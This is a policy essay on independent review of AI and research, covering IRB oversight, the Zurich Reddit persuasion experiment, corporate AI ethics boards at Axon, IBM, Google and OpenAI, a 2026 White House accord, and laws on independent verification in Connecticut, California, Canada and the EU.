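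### Who checks the boards

About 2,300 institutional review boards were reviewing federally regulated research in the United States in 2021, and the government inspected few of them. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. The Office for Human Research Protections averaged seven, which is less than 1% of the boards it oversees. It had about 21 staff, three or four of whom worked on compliance.

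In 52% of its routine inspections, OHRP concluded that the board's own conduct had broken the rules. This isn't directly comparable with the FDA's 4%, which counts only the worst cases. FDA inspectors also look at no more than three protocols, while OHRP sends eight to ten people, who examine 30 to 50 studies and sit in on one or two board meetings. Many boards would probably look worse if someone examined them that closely.

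GAO recommended that the two agencies assess each year whether they were inspecting enough boards, and that HHS convene people to work out how to measure the boards' effectiveness. HHS agreed. JD Supra reported that OHRP took the question of measuring effectiveness to its expert advisers, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP). The committee responded in October 2023.

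HHS has since abolished the committee, effective March 31, 2025, according to its *SACHRP Committee* page. In July 2025 it dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, who had been in the job for six months. Klote had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a new staff member to study parts of the revised Common Rule, according to *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025). The advocacy group Public Citizen reported in June 2025 that OHRP was down to about 10 staff and needed about 40. PureSource News gave the same staff number in 2026 and quoted an HHS spokeswoman as saying the office "remains fully engaged and capable".

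IRBs still have to follow the Common Rule, but they now have less reason to expect an inspection. JBizNews' *Tiny HHS office tasked with protecting research participants' safety* describes a case from 2021, when OHRP received a report that a participant in a New York State Psychiatric Institute study of a treatment for depression and reduced mobility had died by suicide. OHRP's investigation uncovered problems far beyond that study, including in how the institute's ethics board reviewed proposals. An office of ten people can't do many such investigations, so similar problems may go unnoticed. A law that created AI review boards without paying for inspectors would leave them with just as little oversight from the start.

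### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A recent AI experiment went ahead even though an ethics committee had identified problems with it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured success by the "deltas" that users award to commenters who change their minds.

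For some personalised replies, a second model guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning from old posts, and the first model used the guesses in its argument. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, but the users had not agreed to take part and did not know they were in an experiment.

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project. According to the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the committee's assessments were only recommendations, and the university said the researchers were responsible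 for their own work. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that they did not follow the advice. Their write-up nevertheless cited the committee's approval.

The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university at first stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its ethics committees would review future studies more strictly. Reddit made formal legal demands, and the researchers abandoned the study. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in research provide a service and must hear about its risks, even low ones.

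The committee needed the power to hold the study back until the researchers had dealt with the main objections, as an American IRB can for the research it covers. Stricter review would not have been enough, because the committee's advice already covered those objections. The review may even have made things worse, since it gave the researchers an approval to cite. A company with an advisory AI board could likewise announce that the board had reviewed a product without mentioning what the board said.

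### Whether IRBs prevent harm

Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of research on IRBs in 2011. Grady, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, described the result in CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*. The review found 45 studies from the previous 20 to 30 years, and "none even attempted to measure how effective IRBs were" at protecting people.

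GAO later found no validated measure of how well boards protect research subjects, citing four reviews, the latest from 2020. One of them, by Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues, was the first systematic analysis of tools for assessing IRB quality. It covered ten tools, according to Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight*. Experts and officials told GAO that the available measures do not directly examine whether a board makes ethical decisions or protects subjects.

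Part of the difficulty is that no one can observe the harm a board prevents. Suppose a board makes researchers lower the dose of a drug and none of the subjects falls ill. The board may have saved several people, or the original dose may have been safe. To find out, someone would have to run similar studies without review, which the Common Rule forbids for the research it covers. Sponsors, investigators and institutions also have duties to protect subjects, so it is hard to tell who deserves the credit when nothing goes wrong.

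HHS considered a central database of adverse events, which are medical problems that subjects suffer during a study, whatever the cause. It could then have compared boards by the rates of adverse events in the studies they oversaw. HHS dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that figures from such varied studies would support general conclusions. A board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews surveys, even if it reviews them well.

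Even a clear harm may not show whether a board did well. In the SUPPORT trial, which ran at 22 American sites from 2004 to 2009, researchers assigned premature infants to higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within accepted guidelines. The infants on less oxygen had less of an eye disorder that can cause blindness, but significantly more of them died. In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) concluded that the board at the lead site had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including death. OHRP then suspended its compliance action while it worked out what "reasonably foreseeable" meant, and it was still finalising that guidance ten years later. Meanwhile, paediatricians had changed their guidelines in favour of more oxygen because of the trial, so the board's approval probably both kept important information from parents and made later infants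 safer.

Critics think it is damning that the system has run for so long without evidence that it works. Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that IRBs probably do more harm than good. In his view, research seldom injures people seriously, while delaying or distorting it leads to the deaths of patients who would have benefited. Schneider also thinks boards are bound to decide badly, because they apply vague principles with little accountability and few of the procedures that keep courts consistent.

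Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, makes a narrower case in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010). He argues that officials designed the rules for medical experiments, then extended them to interviews and other social research with little evidence that such research was hurting anyone and little input from the people who did it. This is an uncomfortable precedent for extending the same model to AI.

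Defenders can reply that a board affects research before it meets, because researchers who know that outsiders will read their plan leave out things they couldn't defend. Studies of board decisions won't count those changes. The people running the Tuskegee study also judged it, and it lasted forty years. Many defenders accept that this argument is not enough. A consortium of IRB leaders and research ethicists says in Penn Medicine's *The Problem* that work on measuring effectiveness is long overdue.

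Neither side can quantify its main claim. Schneider is right that those who want to impose a burdensome system should have to show that it works, but nobody has reliably counted the lives lost to delay either. The critics are most convincing about low-risk research, where even a short delay is hard to justify because there is so little harm to prevent. The case for review is strongest for studies that could kill or injure people who don't understand what they have agreed to.

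### Which findings apply to AI

AI review boards will probably be less consistent than IRBs. IRBs have one federal rule and decades of guidance to work from, and they still disagree about identical protocols. The first AI boards would have neither, so boards in two cities could reach opposite decisions about the same face recognition system just because their members differ.

Schrag's complaint about low-risk research applies too, since most AI uses are closer to a survey than to a drug trial.

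IRBs' focus on consent forms would do more harm with AI, because so many of the people affected never get a form. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* that traditional IRBs struggle to keep pace with AI even in medical research. They propose matching the level of review to how mature a project is and how it could affect people.

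It should be easier to find out whether an AI board does any good than whether an IRB does. A clinical trial may have a few hundred subjects and end after one result, while a welfare agency makes thousands of similar decisions a month and can record how many it later reverses. If the board makes the agency change how its software flags claims, the agency can compare wrongful flags before and after the change, or try the new version in some offices first. A deployment review board that has no such figures after several years will therefore have less excuse than IRBs do, although the figures will miss some harms because many people never appeal.

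## Boards that companies have set up voluntarily

Several technology companies have set up review boards without being legally required to, and most of these boards could only advise. At Axon and OpenAI, outside advisers opposed a product that the chief executive wanted. Those two disputes are the best evidence of how much influence advisers have when their advice is unwelcome.

### Google's external council

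Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019. According to Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, Google closed the council a week after announcing it because of strong resistance to the inclusion of some disputed members. The council had no time to make decisions or disagree with management.

The episode mainly shows the risk of appointing board members without first asking critics about them. Google learned how strongly people objected to some of its choices only after it published the list of names. Consulting critics first might have delayed the launch by a few weeks, but a board can't review anything if people reject it as soon as it is announced.

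### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon, which was called Taser until 2017, sells electroshock weapons, body cameras and software to police forces. It founded an AI Ethics Board to advise it on developing and deploying AI for policing, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*. The Policing Project, based at New York University School of Law, ran the board's meetings and research from 2019 to 2022 and produced its reports.

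The Axon AI Ethics Board had eleven outside members at the time of its first report, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy. By 2022 it had twelve, including Ryan Calo, the law professor who had proposed consumer review boards in 2013.

Axon's ethics board had no veto, but it could publish its reports. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that the board's operating principles also required Axon to consult it before announcing a plan like the armed drone (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

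Axon's board had its best-known success in 2019, when it advised the company to keep face recognition off body cameras and the company agreed. In a Policing Project press release on the advice, Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, said the technology should stay off the cameras until it could accurately help officers identify people. The members who later resigned also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to promote legislation on licence plate readers.

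These were real changes, although the members were judging their own influence. Face recognition was also a fairly easy case, because a company gives up little by holding back a product that doesn't work well enough yet.

Axon's board spent more than a year studying Project ION, a Taser that the company could mount on a drone or robot. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only when it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot.

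The resigning members later explained the vote in a report the Policing Project summarised. They accepted that the weapon might save lives, but police had already misused Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint. A literature review the board commissioned also found mixed evidence on whether Tasers change how often officers use force. Members expected police to use the drones disproportionately against Black people and other marginalised groups.

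The board had also worked out safeguards: Axon should never release a drone that fires autonomously, officers should have to try de-escalation first, and a police agency should need approval from its legislature. The majority credited Axon for being willing to adopt meaningful safeguards but still voted no, because some police agencies fail to enforce their own policies or punish officers who break them. An engineer could have confirmed that the drone never fired by itself, but that wouldn't have settled whether these agencies should have it.

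Weeks later, after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places. The drones would be kept on site and linked to surveillance cameras. The board had never reviewed this use. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce it without consulting the board.

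On June 6, nine of the twelve members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they noted that Axon had rejected their advice before and that they had always known they were "advisory only", but they would not accept that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. According to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith had defended the announcement by arguing that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, but the company halted the project.

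The vote did not stop Axon, but the highly publicized resignations did so immediately. However, members can resign only once, and they then lose their influence inside the company and their access to its plans.

The halt was temporary. By April 2023 Axon was writing about "less-lethal robotic payloads" on its website, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September it told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale. Meanwhile, a foundation that held Axon shares had asked other shareholders to vote to end the drone work. Axon had also apparently removed the old board's reports from its website, and much of the board's work is still public only because the Policing Project kept its own copies.

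### Axon's second council and the return of face recognition

Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. Its members are community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. They comment on a limited number of early-stage products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it and that Axon had not published its operating principles or any reports from it. The company has since posted a year-end report for 2023.

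The new council is weaker on paper than the old board, because an Axon executive is in charge and the limit on products means a controversial one may never reach the council. When The Markup asked whether the council was advising on the armed drone, the company did not answer directly.

Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on the company's body cameras with up to 50 officers. They were the first force in the world to try the system, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a limited trial of feasibility and functionality. In an Associated Press story carried by the Daily Herald, Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate,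 testing or expert vetting. Smith replied that the pilot was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch.

The trial doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 advice to wait until the technology was good enough, since face recognition can improve a lot in six years. But the people who set that condition had left, so Axon judged for itself whether the technology had met it. Axon (2025) wrote that it was proceeding "with insights from" its new council, which could mean that the council backed the trial or that it objected and the company went ahead anyway. Readers of the University of Zurich's Reddit study faced the same ambiguity in its reference to ethics approval.

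### IBM's internal board

IBM, by contrast, kept its AI Ethics Board entirely inside the company. The board's mandate is to define, maintain and advise on IBM's AI ethics policies, according to Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, which appears on IBM's website and draws on a case study by the research firm Gartner. IBM Research's global AI ethics leader and the company's chief privacy and trust officer co-chair the board, and the other members come from different parts of the business. A committee of senior leaders above the board sets the overall strategy.

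Most of the sorting happens within the business units. Each unit has a "focal point", an employee who is the first contact for ethical concerns. If a team wants to sell software that ranks job applicants, the focal point considers what the software is for, who will use it, whether it could cause harm or violate anyone's rights, and whether it complies with privacy law, and also compares it with cases the board has already reviewed. A low-risk project can be cleared at this stage, while a riskier one gets a formal assessment and goes to the board. Some uses are listed as always requiring the board's approval.

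This is a sensible answer to the worry that review is too slow for software. The list gives the board some formal authority, and earlier cases make its decisions easier to predict. Axon's outside board took more than a year to review one weapon, which would be far too slow for a company with thousands of AI projects.

Reed doesn't describe any case in which the board and IBM's management disagreed. The focal points may settle problems early, the board may refuse projects in private, or IBM employees may rarely block something that IBM badly wants. The benefits Reed lists are mostly about scale and speed, which matter to the company, and none is a measured reduction in harm to anyone outside it.

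### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025, to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions between people and its products, chiefly ChatGPT. The council had eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, but OpenAI's page listed only six by June 2026. OpenAI addressed the council's powers in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

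The arrangement seems to have worked well for some features. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It also worked with the council on letting adults name a trusted contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In each case, OpenAI had already decided to build the feature and wanted advice on how to do it.

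Hours after OpenAI introduced its wellbeing council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead with this "adult mode" when the members unanimously opposed it at a briefing in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and thought minors would get around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

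The members had good reason to worry about age checks, because OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that error rate could let around 12 million of them past the check.

In March, OpenAI first postponed adult mode and then shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, describes several causes. Engineers struggled to train models to write explicit material without also producing illegal scenarios. Some employees thought the project didn't fit the company's mission, and some investors thought it offered little profit relative to the risk to OpenAI's reputation. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reports that the feature still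 had no launch date in September.

The council got the outcome it wanted, at least for now, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much its advice contributed. If the age checks had worked and investors had expected large profits, the same unanimous advice might have changed nothing. OpenAI now says it will study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. A board with real power could have required that research before Altman announced anything.

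### Power over the company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps choose the people who run the company but doesn't review products.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public mission and the interests of people its activities affect. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) examined who could overrule the company's management. A trust designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. They also helped select the first trustees.

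The trustees' power to appoint a majority of the directors is far greater than any power Axon or OpenAI gave its advisers, but it would be a clumsy way to stop a particular release. The trustees would have to hear about the release in time, decide that it was bad enough to act on, and then either persuade the directors they had appointed to overrule management or replace them with directors who would. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on this.

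OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, because it can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is the nearest thing to an IRB's veto at either company. It isn't purely voluntary, because it appears in a memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, ordinarily decides whether to release a model, so the committee would have to step in to stop a release. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI's business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, although the committee's chair does not.

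OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about relying on a board's formal power. In November 2023 its board used its authority to fire CEO Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the dispute came from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so it didn't test a safety veto. But a board that refused a very profitable product could face similar pressure from employees and investors.

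Control over a company and review of its products can support each other. Directors whom management can't dismiss could protect a review board from closure, and the review board could tell them which products need their attention. Neither is a good substitute for the other, though. Trustees who meet to choose directors, for example, are unlikely to know how a welfare agency uses the company's model.

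### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

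Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The text suggests only that it may "make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Some companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much and pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI. Shri Narayanan, also at the university, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate.

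The companies did not set dates until December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
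| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates are an improvement because anyone can check in January whether a company has named its auditor. But Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses them faces no penalty. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the last promise is only to "aim" for a meeting. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had found anything.

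The committees also differ from a deployment review board. Their members are company directors, who can order management to act. The accord tasks them with checking whether the company follows its own controls. It neither reserves a seat for people affected by the models nor requires the directors to consider particular uses.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the same month as the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's and examine models before release. Anthropic then arranged with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, welcome independent evaluation but doubt that these arrangements will provide it.

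Their main objection is that the company controls the terms. It decides whom to invite, what they may see, how long they have and often what they may publish. If it also pays the evaluators, they have a reason to please it. Kalkar and colleagues report that publishing the findings has already caused tensions, and that limits on time and information raise questions about the quality of the tests. They also cite earlier complaints from outside evaluators about very short deadlines and restricted access to models.

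Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations with an interest in how this market develops, including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. Their argument is still persuasive, because commercial research boards and their drug company clients have a similar problem. An embedded evaluator may even find it harder to stay independent than an outside one. Working with the engineers every day will teach an evaluator things that no visitor would learn, but the evaluator may also come to share the engineers' view of which risks are acceptable.

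Embedding evaluators in a company is still worthwhile, because outside evaluators often can't test the most important claims when the company holds the model, the logs and the data. This access would be much more valuable if evaluators could publish unfavourable findings without the company's permission.

### What these checks leave undecided

The accord's auditors and the embedded evaluators mostly examine a company's models and controls. They might test whether a model helps people break into computer networks, or whether the company's safeguards prevent this.

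These questions are important, but the answers provide little information about most uses of the model. In an example from Kalkar and colleagues, one model screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may need independent verification. They argue that a finding should apply only to a specified version, purpose, setting and group of users, and shouldn't transfer automatically to another. An auditor who approves a developer's controls in California hasn't examined an employer in Ohio that uses the model to reject applicants, and may not know that the employer exists.

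Verification in the right setting would solve much of this. An evaluator could go to the employer, test the tool on its applicants and report how often it wrongly rejects qualified people. Suppose the error rate is 4%, the same as for the human recruiters, but the tool's mistakes mostly affect people returning to work after an illness. If there is a standard, the evaluator can compare the result with it. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether the employer may use the tool anyway. Kalkar and colleagues don't want verifiers to decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation, partly to protect them from accusations of ideological bias.

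Of these boards, Axon's first came closest to making such a decision. It considered a specific weapon, the police who would use it and the people they might use it on, and rejected it. IBM's board may do something similar in private.

### What a voluntary footing allows, and what it has not survived

Companies can set up voluntary boards quickly because they don't have to wait for a legislature to define a high-risk system. Google announced a council without such a law, and OpenAI consulted psychologists about parental controls before formally appointing them. A company can also change a board's design if it doesn't work.

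A company can also consult a voluntary board early in a product's development. Axon's former board members wrote that they had seen both what police suppliers were making and what they were "thinking about producing in the future". Regulators and courts often don't examine a product until it is on sale or has hurt someone. A company will probably show more to a board it chose than to an inspector it fears, and the board can give advice while the design is still cheap to change.

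Voluntary boards can make binding decisions. Schuett and colleagues mention that Meta's Oversight Board does so for content on Facebook and Instagram. A company could give a board the same power over its AI products, but few have shown any wish to.

The arrangement has worked badly when a chief executive strongly wanted something. Smith announced the school drones against the pleas of Axon's board, and Altman announced adult mode within hours of introducing OpenAI's council. After a chief executive has publicly promised a product, taking advice against it means an embarrassing retreat. Both companies did retreat, Axon only temporarily, but in each case the advice was only part of the pressure.

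Axon's first board left little lasting protection. Its replacement was less independent, its reports disappeared from the company's website, and Axon returned to both technologies the board had opposed. A company that wants its promises to last could at least have an outside organisation keep and publish its board's reports, as the Policing Project did almost by accident.

In 2013, Calo suggested that companies set up committees of their own employees. He later joined a board of outsiders with more expertise and independence than he had asked for. After resigning, he told The Markup that ethics is good, "But law needs to be a backstop."

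## Ways to require independent review by law

Calo's backstop could be a law that rewards companies for using an independent reviewer, sets conditions on the systems that government agencies run, orders companies to have their systems assessed, or forbids them to start without permission. Stricter obligations depend less on a company's goodwill. But most of the laws passed so far require a test or a document, and let the organisation that wants the system decide whether to use it.

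### Rewards for using a reviewer

Two years after Calo proposed consumer review boards, the White House drafted a bill that would have given something similar a place in federal law. Under the Obama Administration's *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* (2015), a company that used personal data in a way that was unreasonable in its context would have had to analyse the privacy risks, warn people and give them some control. It could skip the extra warning and control if a Privacy Review Board, approved by the FTC, supervised the analysis and made four findings:

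- It was impractical to give people the extra notice and control.
- The analysis was likely to bring substantial benefits, and not only to the company.
- The company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the privacy risks.
- The likely benefits outweighed the likely privacy risks.

If a supermarket had wanted to search its loyalty-card records for early signs of diabetes, the board would have had to consider the use itself, including what shoppers stood to gain, and not just the security of the data.

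The draft was much vaguer about who would sit on these boards. The boards could be inside or outside the company, and the FTC was to weigh "the costs and benefits of levels of independence and expertise" when it set the minimum requirements. Applicants could go to court to challenge the FTC's decision on whether to approve a board, but the draft gave shoppers no specific appeal against a board's findings. It also exempted government bodies.

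FTC commissioner Julie Brill said of the draft Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act that "there's no there there", according to National Law Review's *FTC Commissioner Comments on Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights* (2015). The law firm Wiley predicted in *President's Controversial Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act Informs Federal Privacy Dialogue* that the bill would struggle to pass, and Congress never passed it. The bill's review boards offered companies relief from a duty that the bill itself would have created, so companies had no reason to set up a board once the bill failed.

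Connecticut instead offers help in court to companies that volunteer to have their AI models verified. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot programme that runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), which will check whether AI models meet standards for preventing harm. A company sued for personal injury or property damage can show the court that an IVO had verified its model, provided the harm falls within the scope the state approved. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. It can never use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

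Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes IVOs, calls this "a meaningful market incentive". That may well be true for a company whose chatbot could injure someone, but the incentive is very weak for most of the uses that a deployment review board would see. A rejected job applicant or a claimant whose benefit stops will usually complain of discrimination or lost income, not injury or property damage. Verification is admissible "solely" in injury and damage cases, so an employer could not use it to defend against a discrimination claim.

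The Connecticut pilot also gives verifiers unusual influence over how much risk is acceptable, and for whom, a value judgment that a mixed board is supposed to make. Each applicant, a firm of technical experts, proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant.

An early version of California's SB 813 offered a much bigger reward for certification. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued the developer of a certified product for injury or damage, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a strong reason to look for a lenient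 certifier. People injured by a leniently certified product would then have had more to prove in court.

Legislators dropped the presumption. By July 2026 the bill instead included a seven-member commission, which did not survive either. Its members would have been two business representatives, an academic expert on AI safety, one member each for civil society and workers, the president of the state's accountancy board and the attorney general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for every industry. The commission would have written those standards and set the criteria for IVOs, not reviewed individual uses, but it was the closest any of the American IVO laws came to a mixed board.

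The text that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for removing them. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No one has to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. If a company does have an audit and someone later sues it, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

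Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It will help companies that already want an outside opinion find a competent one, but it doesn't require any company to get one.

### Conditions on government's own use

A government can set binding rules for its own departments without regulating anyone else. The Canadian Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions about people or businesses. The department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The department must consult at least one outside expert at levels II and III and at least two at level IV, and must publish the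 review or a plain-language summary of it. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and a senior official or the Treasury Board must approve the system.

Canada's peer review is the closest of these rules to a review of a particular use, because the experts look at one system in one department. But they only advise, and the department chooses them. They can come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a contractor. None of them has to be a layperson or represent the people the system will affect. A complete review could consist of a data scientist telling the immigration department that its model sorts visa applications accurately.

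In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems and complete an impact assessment before using them. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system. If a system does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, the agency is supposed to stop using it.

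An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or get in the way of critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. Giving the officer this power is a problem because the officer's job also includes promoting AI in the agency. An IRB can also waive consent, but no member of the research team votes on the waiver.

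A rule that binds only the agency may not be enough when a vendor holds the evidence, because even a willing agency could not give a review board what it needed. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithm. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency could not supply it reliably, completely or on time, which impaired later audits. This problem is easiest to fix before purchase, when the agency can still make access to the data a term of the contract.

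Agencies also need to know which systems they have. California law already requires the state's Department of Technology to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, and to report on it every year. An inventory doesn't replace independent review, but without one a board would know only about the systems that people reported to it.

### Compulsory assessments and audits

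The European Union's AI Act applies to both companies and governments. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, providers do this assessment themselves. The main exception is biometrics, where an outside "notified body" sometimes has to do it.

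Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must then notify a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to wait for its approval.

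This assessment covers many of the right questions about using AI in a particular setting. If a welfare agency has to write down that its fraud score may delay payments to honest claimants, it will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew, although the agency writes the answers itself.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27 and postponed them (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation Has Been Published*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into products have until August 2, 2028 (Leaseurope, *New Application Dates for High-Risk AI System Rules*, 2026). The postponed uses include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), where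 people have little chance to refuse the use of AI.

The same package added outright bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The bans start on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A legislature that is sure a use is unacceptable should ban it this way rather than send it to a review board, which would waste time on it and might be persuaded to allow it with conditions.

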